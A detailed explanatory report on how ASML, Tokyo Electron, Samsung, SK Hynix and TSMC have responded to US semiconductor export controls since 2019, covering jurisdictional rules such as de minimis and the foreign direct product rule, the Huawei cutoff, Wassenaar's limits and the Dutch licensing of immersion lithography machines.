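# How ASML, Tokyo Electron, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have responded to US chip export controls since 2019

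## The five companies and the basic terms of export control

Since 2019 the United States has tried to keep China from obtaining the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. It does this through export controls, which are rules on which goods and services may go to which foreign buyers. It needs the cooperation of other countries because several steps in making these chips depend on foreign companies. Five of them matter most. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, builds many of the other machines in a chip factory. Samsung and SK Hynix, in South Korea, make memory chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures chips that other companies design. All five sell to Chinese customers or run factories in China, so the controls cost them business. How far each has gone along with the controls depends on which countries'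 laws bind it and how it has judged its own interests.

### From design to packaging

American companies usually design AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, attributes the strong demand for advanced manufacturing to Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. These companies send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies in factories called fabs.

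Inside the fab, a silicon wafer goes through the same cycle dozens of times, and each cycle leaves one patterned layer. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer. A second coats the film with a light-sensitive liquid, and a lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating. A developer washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine removes the film exposed underneath.

ASML supplies lithography machines. Its most advanced models use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and no other company sells them. It also sells older immersion DUV machines, which use deep ultraviolet light with water between the lens and the wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, ASML holds about 83% of the lithography market and shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion machines in 2025. Immersion machines still print most of the layers on every advanced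 chip, and they can make fairly advanced chips without EUV, though at higher cost. Much of the later argument between the US and Dutch governments is about these older machines.

Chipmakers use Tokyo Electron's machines before and after ASML's. In 2025 the company had 91% of the world market in coater/developers, which apply and develop the light-sensitive coating, but only 23% in dry etching. Both figures come from Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which Tokyo Electron commissioned. The difference matters for export controls. A chokepoint is a production stage that so few suppliers can perform that their refusal stops or slows everyone who depends on it. EUV is clearly one, and coater/developers come close. Tokyo Electron could not make etching a chokepoint by itself, since a customer it turned away could try a competitor. Its largest competitors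 are American. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first by revenue, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, and all but ASML and Tokyo Electron are US companies.

The fab that runs these machines most likely belongs to TSMC. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier. Samsung, which also makes memory chips, had about 6%, and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5%. SMIC has been catching up with Samsung, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) found the same for the second quarter. Zeng expects TSMC's share to reach 44% in 2026, but this uses IDC's broader definition of the market, which includes companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips.

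An accelerator also needs fast memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips, and three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, but the two Korean companies' combined share was also around 80%. No Chinese maker appears in the HBM figures. In DRAM, the ordinary working memory on which HBM is based, the Chinese company CXMT grew its share from 4% to 10% over the same year.

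The last step is packaging, which places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a shared base that carries signals between them. TSMC also does the packaging, using a process it calls CoWoS, and Zeng puts its capacity target at 125,000 wafers a month.

### Licences, the Entity List and the rules of October 2022

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale, shipment or service that the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls covered in this report and decides on licences. How restrictive a licence requirement is depends largely on the review policy, which BIS announces in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves a real chance of approval.

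Some licence requirements apply to particular products, while others apply to particular customers, such as those on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which nobody may supply controlled goods without a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an organisation can be listed if there is reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides who is listed. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a Chinese company on the list.

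That same document contains the rules of October 2022, the broadest US controls on chips up to that point. BIS required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and computers containing them, and to supply goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also required them for certain advanced chipmaking tools, for any item under US jurisdiction that the seller knew was going to a Chinese fab making advanced chips, and for help given to such a fab by "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States, among others). *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the dividing line at manufacturing processes of roughly 14 to 18 nanometres and below, where smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. For chips and supercomputers, BIS added versions of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with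 US technology, software or equipment, so TSMC had to comply in Taiwan. BIS added no such extension for chipmaking tools as a class, so a machine from a Dutch or Japanese factory stayed outside the rules if it had little American content and no US persons were involved in its sale or upkeep.

Within two weeks of the new US curbs in 2022, ASML's managers said the direct effect on the company would be small. In Bloomberg's *ASML Sees 'Fairly Limited' Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022), the chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said this was because ASML was "a European company with limited US technology" and could keep shipping its less sophisticated machines from Europe. The chief executive, Peter Wennink, put the indirect effect at about 5% of the order backlog. Meanwhile, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were pulling their staff out of China's largest memory chipmaker.

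American toolmakers therefore had reason to complain, and they did. The Diplomat's *Why Europe Struggles With US Export Controls on China* (2022) warned that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASMI could begin making the machines China needed within months. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argue that Chinese fabs then replaced American machines with domestic and third-country ones, and that Washington should limit further unilateral controls and give allies incentives to join common ones. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, another American toolmaker, helped pay for that study. Its account of the legal asymmetry is sound, but its sponsors had an obvious interest in a high estimate of how much business moved.

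### Wassenaar and the turn to small groups

Supplying countries ordinarily prevent this kind of asymmetry by controlling the same goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement has been a forum for this since 1996. Its 42 member states agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia, but not China or Taiwan, although Taiwan follows similar lists. In its October 2022 rules, BIS said it would replace its own controls on chips and tools with multilateral ones if a body of this kind adopted them.

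That was unlikely. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* explains that members take all decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an addition to the lists. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked several, including controls on chipmaking equipment. The other members cannot expel Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* points out that the arrangement has no expulsion procedure, and that any attempt would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. Even without a veto, a new entry can take up to three years.

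Wassenaar's rules are also part of the explanation. Members agree to require export licences for listed goods, but each decides for itself whether to grant them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Wassenaar lacks the "no undercut" rule of its Cold War predecessor, COCOM, so one member may approve a sale that another has refused. Washington wanted licences refused for China specifically. Even if members had voted unanimously to list immersion lithography, the Dutch government could still have licensed every machine to China.

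Washington needed agreement from the few governments whose companies make the tools, and in January 2023 it reached one with the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that officials described it as an "understanding" more than a formal deal. The three governments published no text. Taiwan had already said it would support enforcement of the US rule on foreign-made chips. In September 2024 BIS extended this approach by letting exporters ship certain technologies without a licence to countries that adopt equivalent controls. Japan, Australia and nine European countries had adopted or announced such controls by then.

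The European Union has since worked around the veto. It lacks the authority to write uniform controls from scratch, because its member states, not the Union, sit in Wassenaar. In 2025 the European Commission therefore treated the blocked items as commitments that member states had accepted as Wassenaar participants. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) traces this reading to Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation. The Commission did much the same in 2026. The newest list, in force since 20 November, adds equipment for inspecting EUV masks and for cleaning single wafers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) and AEB's *Check your material master*. The practice, which lawyers call "Wassenaar minus one", leads more countries to require licences for the same machines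 but does not determine how they decide on applications.

### Five kinds of conduct

A company facing these overlapping rules can act in several ways that look alike from outside.

- Compliance with a binding rule. The company stops because a law that applies to it says it must. TSMC ceased to make chips for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei when a US rule forbade it, as Bits&Chips' *Will ASML escape the latest US export restrictions?* recounts.
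- Alignment through the home government's rule. The company obeys its own government, and it is the government that has moved towards US policy. Late in 2023 the Dutch government withdrew part of a licence under which ASML was shipping two models of immersion machine to China.
- Stopping before any rule requires it. The company gives up business that is still lawful. In October 2022 ASML told its US employees to stop serving customers in China, apparently without distinguishing between fabs, though the new rules were aimed at help for advanced chipmaking.
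- Hedging. The company breaks no rule but uses the time and the gaps that the rules leave. After a Dutch licence requirement took effect in September 2023, ASML obtained permission to keep shipping its best immersion machines to China until the end of the year, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip makers can import critical ASML tools until 2024* reported.
- Open resistance. A company or its government refuses what Washington asks. In October 2022 the Dutch government had still not agreed to stop ASML's immersion sales to China, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, had said that June that the EU should not isolate the country.

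These categories overlap. ASML's instruction to its US staff was compliance where it concerned advanced fabs, but it went further than BIS required for Chinese customers making older chips, perhaps only as a precaution while lawyers worked out which fabs the rules covered. Hedging companies also comply, and are distinguished by what they do where the rules leave them a choice.

"ASML followed the United States" could describe any of the first three, and accounts of the company's EUV machines easily confuse them. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), summarising a briefing for the European Parliament, describes ASML as "cooperating with US authorities" on restrictions in 2019 and again in January 2023, which makes it sound like the company's own choice. According to Bits&Chips, Washington persuaded the Dutch government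 to block EUV exports by appealing to Wassenaar, and ASML could not ship without the government's permission. ASML did not volunteer any restrictions in January 2023 either. ASML (2023) told investors that the new measures would have to become legislation before they took effect, which would take time. It kept selling immersion machines to China for the rest of the year.

The distinction matters because each kind of restraint ends differently. A company that stopped voluntarily can resume whenever it likes. A company complying with US law can resume when BIS changes the rule or grants a licence, or when the company has removed enough American parts and people from the product to escape US jurisdiction. If the restriction comes from the company's home government, only that government can lift it. Two of these restraints can also apply to the same machines. ASML's *Statement regarding partial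 revocation export license* (2024) reported the Dutch decision on the company's licence and, separately, a US rule of October 2023 that restricted some immersion machines for a limited number of advanced fabs. A Chinese fab subject to both would have needed the Dutch and US governments to allow the shipment.

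## Jurisdiction: how US law reaches chips and tools made abroad

US export controls ordinarily cover goods inside the United States and American-made goods anywhere in the world. Chips from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and machines from ASML's Dutch factory are neither, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can still claim jurisdiction over such products under two rules in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The de minimis rule depends on the controlled American parts inside a foreign product, and the foreign direct product rule depends on how the product was made. Under the regulations, a company selling a product within US jurisdiction needs a licence only if a further rule requires one for that product, destination or customer.

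### Counting American parts

A foreign-made machine going to China is usually subject to US export rules if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. This de minimis threshold is 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as North Korea. The manufacturer does the calculation itself, counting controlled content at fair market value. Most American parts may not count, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content as American items that would need a licence or a licence exception to go to the machine's final destination.

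Suppose a Korean company sells an etching machine to a Chinese fab for $10 million. The machine contains $4 million of American parts, but only $2 million worth would need a licence if shipped to China separately. The controlled share is 20%, below the 25% threshold, so BIS has no jurisdiction under this rule. The next model sells for the same price but has one more controlled American subsystem, worth $1 million. Its share is 30%, so the company has to check whether US rules require a licence for that machine or that buyer. The old model would also reach 30%, without a design change, if BIS put another $1 million of its American parts on the control list. The company could bring the newer model down to exactly 25%, which the rule still allows, by replacing $500,000 of controlled parts with Japanese ones.

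BIS can also set the threshold at zero for particular products. A single American chip of a listed type, even one worth $50, would then bring the same $10 million machine under US jurisdiction. BIS set a zero threshold for some of ASML's immersion machines in 2023 and for a much wider range of chipmaking tools in December 2024. A manufacturer can keep most of its American suppliers and stay outside US law under a 25% threshold, but under a zero threshold it has to remove every part of a listed type.

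### Tracing American technology

The foreign direct product rule has no percentage threshold and can apply to a product with no American parts. BIS has written several versions, each combining three conditions.

1. **The US input.** Either the product comes directly from specified US technology or software, or it comes from a plant where a "major component" is itself the product of such technology or software. BIS defined a major component in 2020 as equipment essential to making the item to its design, including testing equipment.
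2. **The foreign product.** Some versions cover only listed items, such as advanced AI chips. Others cover anything made with the US input.
3. **The destination or buyer.** This may be a country, a named organisation or a use, such as a Chinese supercomputer. Most versions also require "knowledge" of where the product is going, which includes having reason to know.

A rule of this kind can easily reach a fab. A chip meets the first condition if engineers test it on just one essential machine derived from American technology, wherever the fab's other equipment comes from.

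### The Huawei cutoff

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, and added 46 more that August. The listing stopped much of Huawei's American supply but left TSMC largely free to continue, because it covered only goods under US jurisdiction. TSMC's chips were not American goods, and the direct product rule then in force applied mainly to items controlled for national security reasons, which did not include ordinary phone chips. TSMC kept making Huawei-designed chips for another year.

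BIS closed this gap on 15 May 2020 with a direct product rule written for Huawei. Its notice in the Federal Register (2020) gives an example that closely matches TSMC's position. In it, a foreign foundry makes a chip designed by Huawei, using equipment that is a product of US technology and is essential to making the chip. The chip is then under US jurisdiction, and the foundry needs a licence to send it to Huawei, even if the design has no American content. Chips already in production on 15 May could still go to Huawei without a licence until 14 September.

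The May rule applied only if Huawei had a part in the design. It did not cover standard memory chips that Samsung or SK Hynix had designed for the general market, and Huawei could in principle have replaced its own processors with another company's. On 17 August BIS removed the condition. The item and its underlying technology no longer had to come from Huawei, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to US Technology Abroad* (2020). It was enough for Huawei to buy or use the product, or act as an intermediary in the sale. A restriction that had applied to TSMC's work for one customer now also covered off-the-shelf chips. BIS also added another 38 affiliates to the list, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei* (2020), and withdrew most of a temporary licence that had let some suppliers keep dealing with Huawei.

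TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May 2020 and stopped shipping on 15 September. Korean newspapers reported that month that Samsung and SK Hynix would end their sales on the same day. In October TSMC's president, C. C. Wei, confirmed that TSMC would ship nothing to Huawei in the fourth quarter. He declined to comment on reports that TSMC had a US permit for limited supplies, according to Caixin's *TSMC Won't Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (2020). Four years later TSMC still maintained that it had supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). By then it had discovered that chips it made for another customer had ended up at Huawei, which raised the question of how much a foundry must know about its customers.

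TSMC gave up a good deal of business when it stopped supplying Huawei, its second-largest customer, which accounted for roughly 14% of its revenue, according to the hardware site KitGuru's *TSMC to stop Huawei shipments in September*. In June 2020 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told shareholders that orders from other customers could fill the gap. Caixin's *Other Customers Could Fill Gap Left By Huawei, TSMC Chief Says* (2020) listed Apple, Qualcomm, Nvidia and Google among them. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reported that second-quarter revenue was up 28.9% on the year before and net profit was up 81%. But TSMC was still shipping to Huawei that quarter, so these figures don't show that other customers had replaced it. The fourth quarter is a better test because TSMC sold Huawei nothing in that period, and its revenue was still slightly higher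 than in the third quarter.

### Why TSMC obeyed so quickly

After the US government publicly called Huawei a security risk in May 2019, TSMC supplied the company for another year. It turned away new orders only once a binding rule covered its own chips, and it used the full grace period to finish work already under way. There is no sign that TSMC went further than the law required, so sympathy with US policy does not explain much of its response.

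TSMC's dependence on American tools probably mattered most. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC caught crossfire US attacks Huawei* put the combined share of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA at more than 40% in 2019 and argued that most of TSMC's equipment was American. The 40% figure does not establish that claim, but the exact share made little difference because one essential machine was enough to bring a chip under the rule. TSMC also could not escape the rule quickly. A toolmaker can redesign its product to avoid an American part, as in the etching machine example, but a foundry would have had to replace whole classes of machines across its fabs, and for some of them the best suppliers were American.

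Fear of penalties is harder to measure, since TSMC said only that the halt was to comply with the law. The Huawei rule applied to the chips, so it would have bound TSMC even without the US stock listing that, as Counterpoint Research pointed out, brings the company under American regulation. The larger threat was that BIS could cut a violator off from American suppliers. When it did this to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, ZTE had to suspend its main operations within weeks. A foundry that lost access to American spare parts, software and repairs could lose far more than 14% of its revenue.

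TSMC objected little to the Huawei restrictions because other customers kept its fabs busy. If its fabs had been half empty, it would still have had to obey, but it would have had a strong reason to lobby for licences and exceptions. The circumstances favoured Washington because the restrictions concerned one buyer at a time of high demand, and TSMC could not work without American tools. The quick result therefore does not show that a toolmaker with a large and growing Chinese market would give in as easily.

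### The equipment rule of December 2024

Until late 2024, Chinese fabs could still buy foreign-made tools that no direct product rule covered, both from foreign companies and from the overseas factories that American toolmakers had been expanding. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited these purchases as its reason for acting when it issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) on 2 December. This created two new versions of the direct product rule. One covers a list of advanced tools going to any buyer in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers a much longer list of tools and components, but only for buyers that BIS has marked with a "footnote 5" on the Entity List. At first there were 16 such buyers, including fabs linked to Huawei and subsidiaries of SMIC. BIS has since extended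 the second version to any factory in China or the other embargoed countries that makes advanced logic or DRAM chips, whether or not its owner is on the Entity List.

The first condition, the US input, is far broader here than it was for Huawei. Suppose the maker of the $10 million etching machine removes every American part but still uses a controller chip from a Taiwanese foundry. The etching machine meets the condition if the foundry made, tested or packaged that chip with equipment derived from US technology. BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip was produced this way, so a listed tool with even one chip in it is a warning sign that they must resolve before shipping. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* says the condition could conceivably cover all the chipmaking equipment in the world, including tools that Chinese companies build with Chinese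 chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then exempted much of the industry. Its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. CustomsMobile's May 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists the same 33. A country outside the list can still free its companies from the first version by adopting equivalent controls, with the same list of tools and the same licensing policy. The second version is more complicated because it depends on where the exporter is headquartered as well as where it ships from. The table shows the rules as BIS published them in December 2024.

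| Who ships, and from where | Advanced tools to any buyer in China | Longer list of tools to the "footnote 5" buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch or Japanese company, from home | No US licence under the new rule | No US licence under the new rule |
| Dutch or Japanese company, from a factory in Malaysia | US licence, unless Malaysia adopts equivalent controls | US licence for one category only |
| South Korean company, from home | US licence, unless South Korea adopts equivalent controls | US licence for the same category, unless South Korea controls it equivalently |
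| Taiwanese company, from home | US licence, unless Taiwan adopts equivalent controls | US licence for the whole list |

Most tools in the "one category" work for both older and advanced chips, including some that help fabs print finer patterns with immersion machines. South Korea gets the milder treatment because BIS places it in a group of close partners that does not include Taiwan.

### Whom Washington binds and whom it persuades

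BIS said it spared the 33 countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the authority to control the important tools themselves. This would explain Taiwan's absence but not that of South Korea, which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. CSIS offers a better explanation, that none of the omitted toolmaking countries had adopted equivalent controls. This does not fit every case either, because Germany was on the list even though Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes it as having resisted alignment with US controls.

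Bargaining seems to account for the rest. *US exempts allies from new China chip equipment export rule* (2024), a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reported in July 2024 that the draft rule would exempt Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. By December, South Korea was no longer among the exempt countries. According to The Columbian, US officials had also raised the possibility of applying American controls directly to Tokyo Electron and ASML, but after months of talks with the Japanese and Dutch governments they did not pursue it. An agreement was more useful to Washington than a unilateral rule because US officials wanted Dutch and Japanese engineers to stop maintaining advanced machines already in Chinese fabs. Rhodium Group notes that BIS cannot control foreign citizens directly as it does "US persons". BIS can restrict spare parts, but it largely needs the engineers' own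 governments to restrict their work.

However, these negotiations took place under a threat, because BIS can remove a country from the list at any time. Rhodium Group reads the exemptions as conditional on further Dutch and Japanese controls. Similarly, the zero threshold for immersion machines does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023, according to a footnote in BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*. A government can therefore make its own licensing decisions as long as its controls are close enough to what the US wants.

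South Korea had accepted a similar bargain in March 2022, when the Department of Commerce exempted it from the direct product rules against Russia after it committed to substantially similar controls. It had more to lose from controls on China, since Samsung and SK Hynix both have large fabs there. US officials told CSIS that the exemption from the China rules was meant to encourage South Korea to join the Dutch and Japanese arrangement. CSIS suspects that South Korea might prefer to stay outside, because China has less reason to retaliate against a government whose companies are only obeying American law. If so, South Korea's absence from the list of exempt countries is little evidence of whether it objects to the controls.

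There was no such choice for chips. The December package also required licences for HBM sold to China, or to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Applications to supply Chinese buyers faced a presumption of denial for all but the oldest types. CSIS names Samsung as the main source of Huawei's HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix make their memory with American tools, so BIS could apply the direct product rule to them as it had to TSMC. The list of 33 countries covers only machines, so it would not have helped them even if South Korea had been on it. Washington therefore bargains mainly over tools made in countries whose cooperation it cannot easily do without, and it regulates the large chipmakers directly.

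### The objection to extraterritorial reach

A state normally has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies abroad. When TSMC made chips in Taiwan and sold them to a Chinese customer, neither ground gave the United States jurisdiction. Critics argue that US law does not apply to an American machine forever, and that a foundry that has bought one should answer to its own government for what it makes with it. European governments made a similar argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France instructed companies to honour their contracts, and Washington withdrew the measure within months.

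A more practical complaint is that, under the US regulations, a company must obey both American export law and its own country's law, and must resolve any conflict between them itself. Allied governments also lose control over their own licensing, and their companies have a reason to avoid American suppliers where they can. China has begun to claim similar powers over foreign products made with Chinese materials.

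BIS replies that it is controlling American technology, whatever the company's nationality. In the December 2024 rule, it argued that the tools were already restricted when they came from the United States, and that foreign versions that could not exist without US technology should be restricted too. It cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs it to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential. International law also allows states some jurisdiction over conduct abroad that threatens their security, though how much is disputed. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, gave a practical reason, saying she had to make sure China could not "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". BIS added that it had limited the rule to particular tools and buyers and had left out countries able to impose their own controls.

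This reply is fairly convincing for TSMC in 2020, because its fabs could not have produced Huawei's chips without American equipment. It is much weaker for a Korean etching machine whose only link to the United States is a Taiwanese chip tested on American equipment. Nearly every modern machine has a link of that kind, so the link does little to distinguish American technology from anyone else's. The rule's limits come from BIS's choice of products, buyers and exempt countries, all of which BIS can change by itself.

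A claim of jurisdiction does not guarantee compliance. CSIS reports that the US government does not expect to enforce the new rule against Chinese companies in China, although the rule covers their tools too. Chinese toolmakers have spent years reducing their use of American suppliers, so threats to cut off those supplies are less effective. The rule is most effective against companies in allied countries that still need American tools, parts or customers, but those countries' governments are also the most likely to object.

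## Alignment through a company's own government: ASML and the Netherlands

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei because US law covered its chips. US law did not cover ASML's most advanced machines when Washington first wanted to keep them out of China, so American officials had to press the Dutch government to restrict them. The Netherlands has since become the main example of alignment, in which a foreign company's or government's restrictions match those of the United States in scope, timing and enforcement. ASML mostly did what Dutch law required, so its response is easier to explain than why Dutch law came to look so much like American law.

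### The EUV licence of 2018

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. Lithography equipment falls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the EU copies Wassenaar's lists into its own dual-use regulation, so the decision belonged to the Dutch government. According to *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020), US officials tried to reverse it, first by looking for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine and, according to one person familiar with the audit, found that its American content was below the 25% de minimis threshold.

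The United States could therefore only try to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. Defense Department officials met Dutch counterparts several times from late 2018, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block it. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July, during Rutte's visit to the White House, US officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government would normally have considered a renewal within eight weeks of the expiry, but it issued no new licence in that time.

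The Dutch government had not announced a refusal, and in January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer on its export licence for China. That month the US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, publicly confirmed that the US was pressing the Dutch to refuse the licence. "We have made it very clear to the Dutch," he said, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The Dutch foreign ministry said only that the government had sovereign discretion over such licences.

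That was legally true, because Washington had no veto. But the same government had approved the same sale a year earlier, and the American campaign is the only publicly known change in between. The public record doesn't show whether the intelligence report changed Dutch minds about the risk or gave Rutte a respectable reason to give way.

### Why the dispute moved to immersion DUV

Without EUV, Chinese fabs still had immersion DUV machines, and these turned out to be more capable than the gap between the two technologies suggests. Dutch export rules use a standard formula for the smallest feature a machine can print in a single exposure:

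smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. In air it cannot exceed 1, so a machine using 193 nm light cannot print anything smaller than about 48 nm. ASML's immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so the limit is about 10 nm even with an aperture of 0.33. The Dutch rules apply to machines that can print 45 nm or less, so they cover immersion machines but not the older DUV machines that work in air.

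A fab can get below the 36 nm limit by dividing one layer of the chip among several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. If an immersion machine prints parallel lines 72 nm apart, measured from centre to centre, the fab can etch them, coat the wafer again and print a second set halfway between the first, leaving lines 36 nm apart. Four exposures could in principle reduce the spacing to 18 nm.

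Each new exposure has to line up with the earlier ones. If lines repeat every 36 nm, with 18 nm gaps between them, a 1.5 nm misalignment narrows one gap to 16.5 nm and widens the next to 19.5 nm. The chip may still work, but larger errors can cause short circuits or broken connections. Export rules therefore also sort immersion machines by "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how far off a machine is when it aligns a new pattern to one it printed earlier on the same wafer. ASML's immersion models all have about the same resolution, and overlay is a major difference between the newer and older ones.

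Multipatterning is expensive because every extra exposure needs its own mask, coating and etching. A layer with three exposures also occupies the lithography machine for about three times as long as a layer with one, and each extra exposure adds to the risk of ruining the chip. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and 99% of chips survive each exposure. About 90% of the chips would work with one exposure per layer, but only about 74% would work with three.

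ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that Chinese chipmakers would be able to reach the 7 nm, 5 nm and eventually 3 nm generations with DUV machines, but that yields would worsen at each step and make production economically unviable (Sterling, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*). Cost has been less of an obstacle than this implies. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that multipatterning costs more and yields less but still lets Huawei produce its Ascend AI chips. A company that cannot order from TSMC has to choose between an expensive chip and none, and the Chinese government has strategic reasons to pay the extra cost.

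The EUV decision of 2019 made it more expensive, but not impossible, for China to produce advanced chips. To limit China's chipmaking further, Washington needed restrictions on machines that ASML was selling to China in large numbers.

### The understanding of January 2023

The United States consulted its allies before issuing the rules of October 2022 but then acted alone. CSIS calls this a major diplomatic gamble, since Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could have taken the sales that American companies lost. On 27 January 2023 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, led talks with Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington. A White House spokesman would not say whether there was a deal on chip technology, according to Fortune (2023). A person familiar with the deal told The New York Times that the countries had reached one and that it included at least some limits on DUV machines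 (*Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access to Chip Tech*). During the negotiations the Dutch and Japanese had worried, much as the Americans had, that foreign competitors would replace their companies if they left the Chinese market.

Each country would write its own measures and not simply adopt the US regulations, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, explained her government's plan to parliament on 8 March. Her letter, in Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), sets out three aims that the cabinet had adopted in December 2022:

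- keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
- avoiding unwanted strategic dependencies in the long run;
- preserving Dutch technological leadership.

The first is the usual purpose of export control. The third can support either allowing or restricting exports, because sales to China pay for ASML's research but may also help future competitors. Schreinemacher wrote that the cabinet had based its conclusion on developments in the technology, and that talks with international partners had "also" shown the need for new controls. She did not name the United States or China. She would have preferred to act through Wassenaar but thought agreement unlikely with Russia as a member, so the Netherlands would set up a national list.

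### The Dutch licence rule of September 2023

Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It is based on a Dutch decree on strategic goods, which in turn rests on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation. That article lets a member state require licences for goods that are not on the common EU list, for reasons of public security or human rights. The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), prohibits anyone from exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. The list includes some machines for depositing thin films, as well as immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which means ASML's NXT:2000i and later models.

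*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) distinguishes controls on listed goods from controls on end users, end uses and services. The Dutch order controls listed goods, so it applies to a machine whoever the buyer is. The ministry considers the buyer only when it reviews the application. Schreinemacher called the measure "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The measure was neutral on its face, but few countries outside the EU both buy such machines and worry the Dutch security services.

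In its official explanation, the Dutch government argues on security grounds that advanced chips can contribute to weapons systems, that it needs to check the buyer and the use before a machine leaves the country, and that the Netherlands' unusual position in the industry gives it an added responsibility. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year afterwards.

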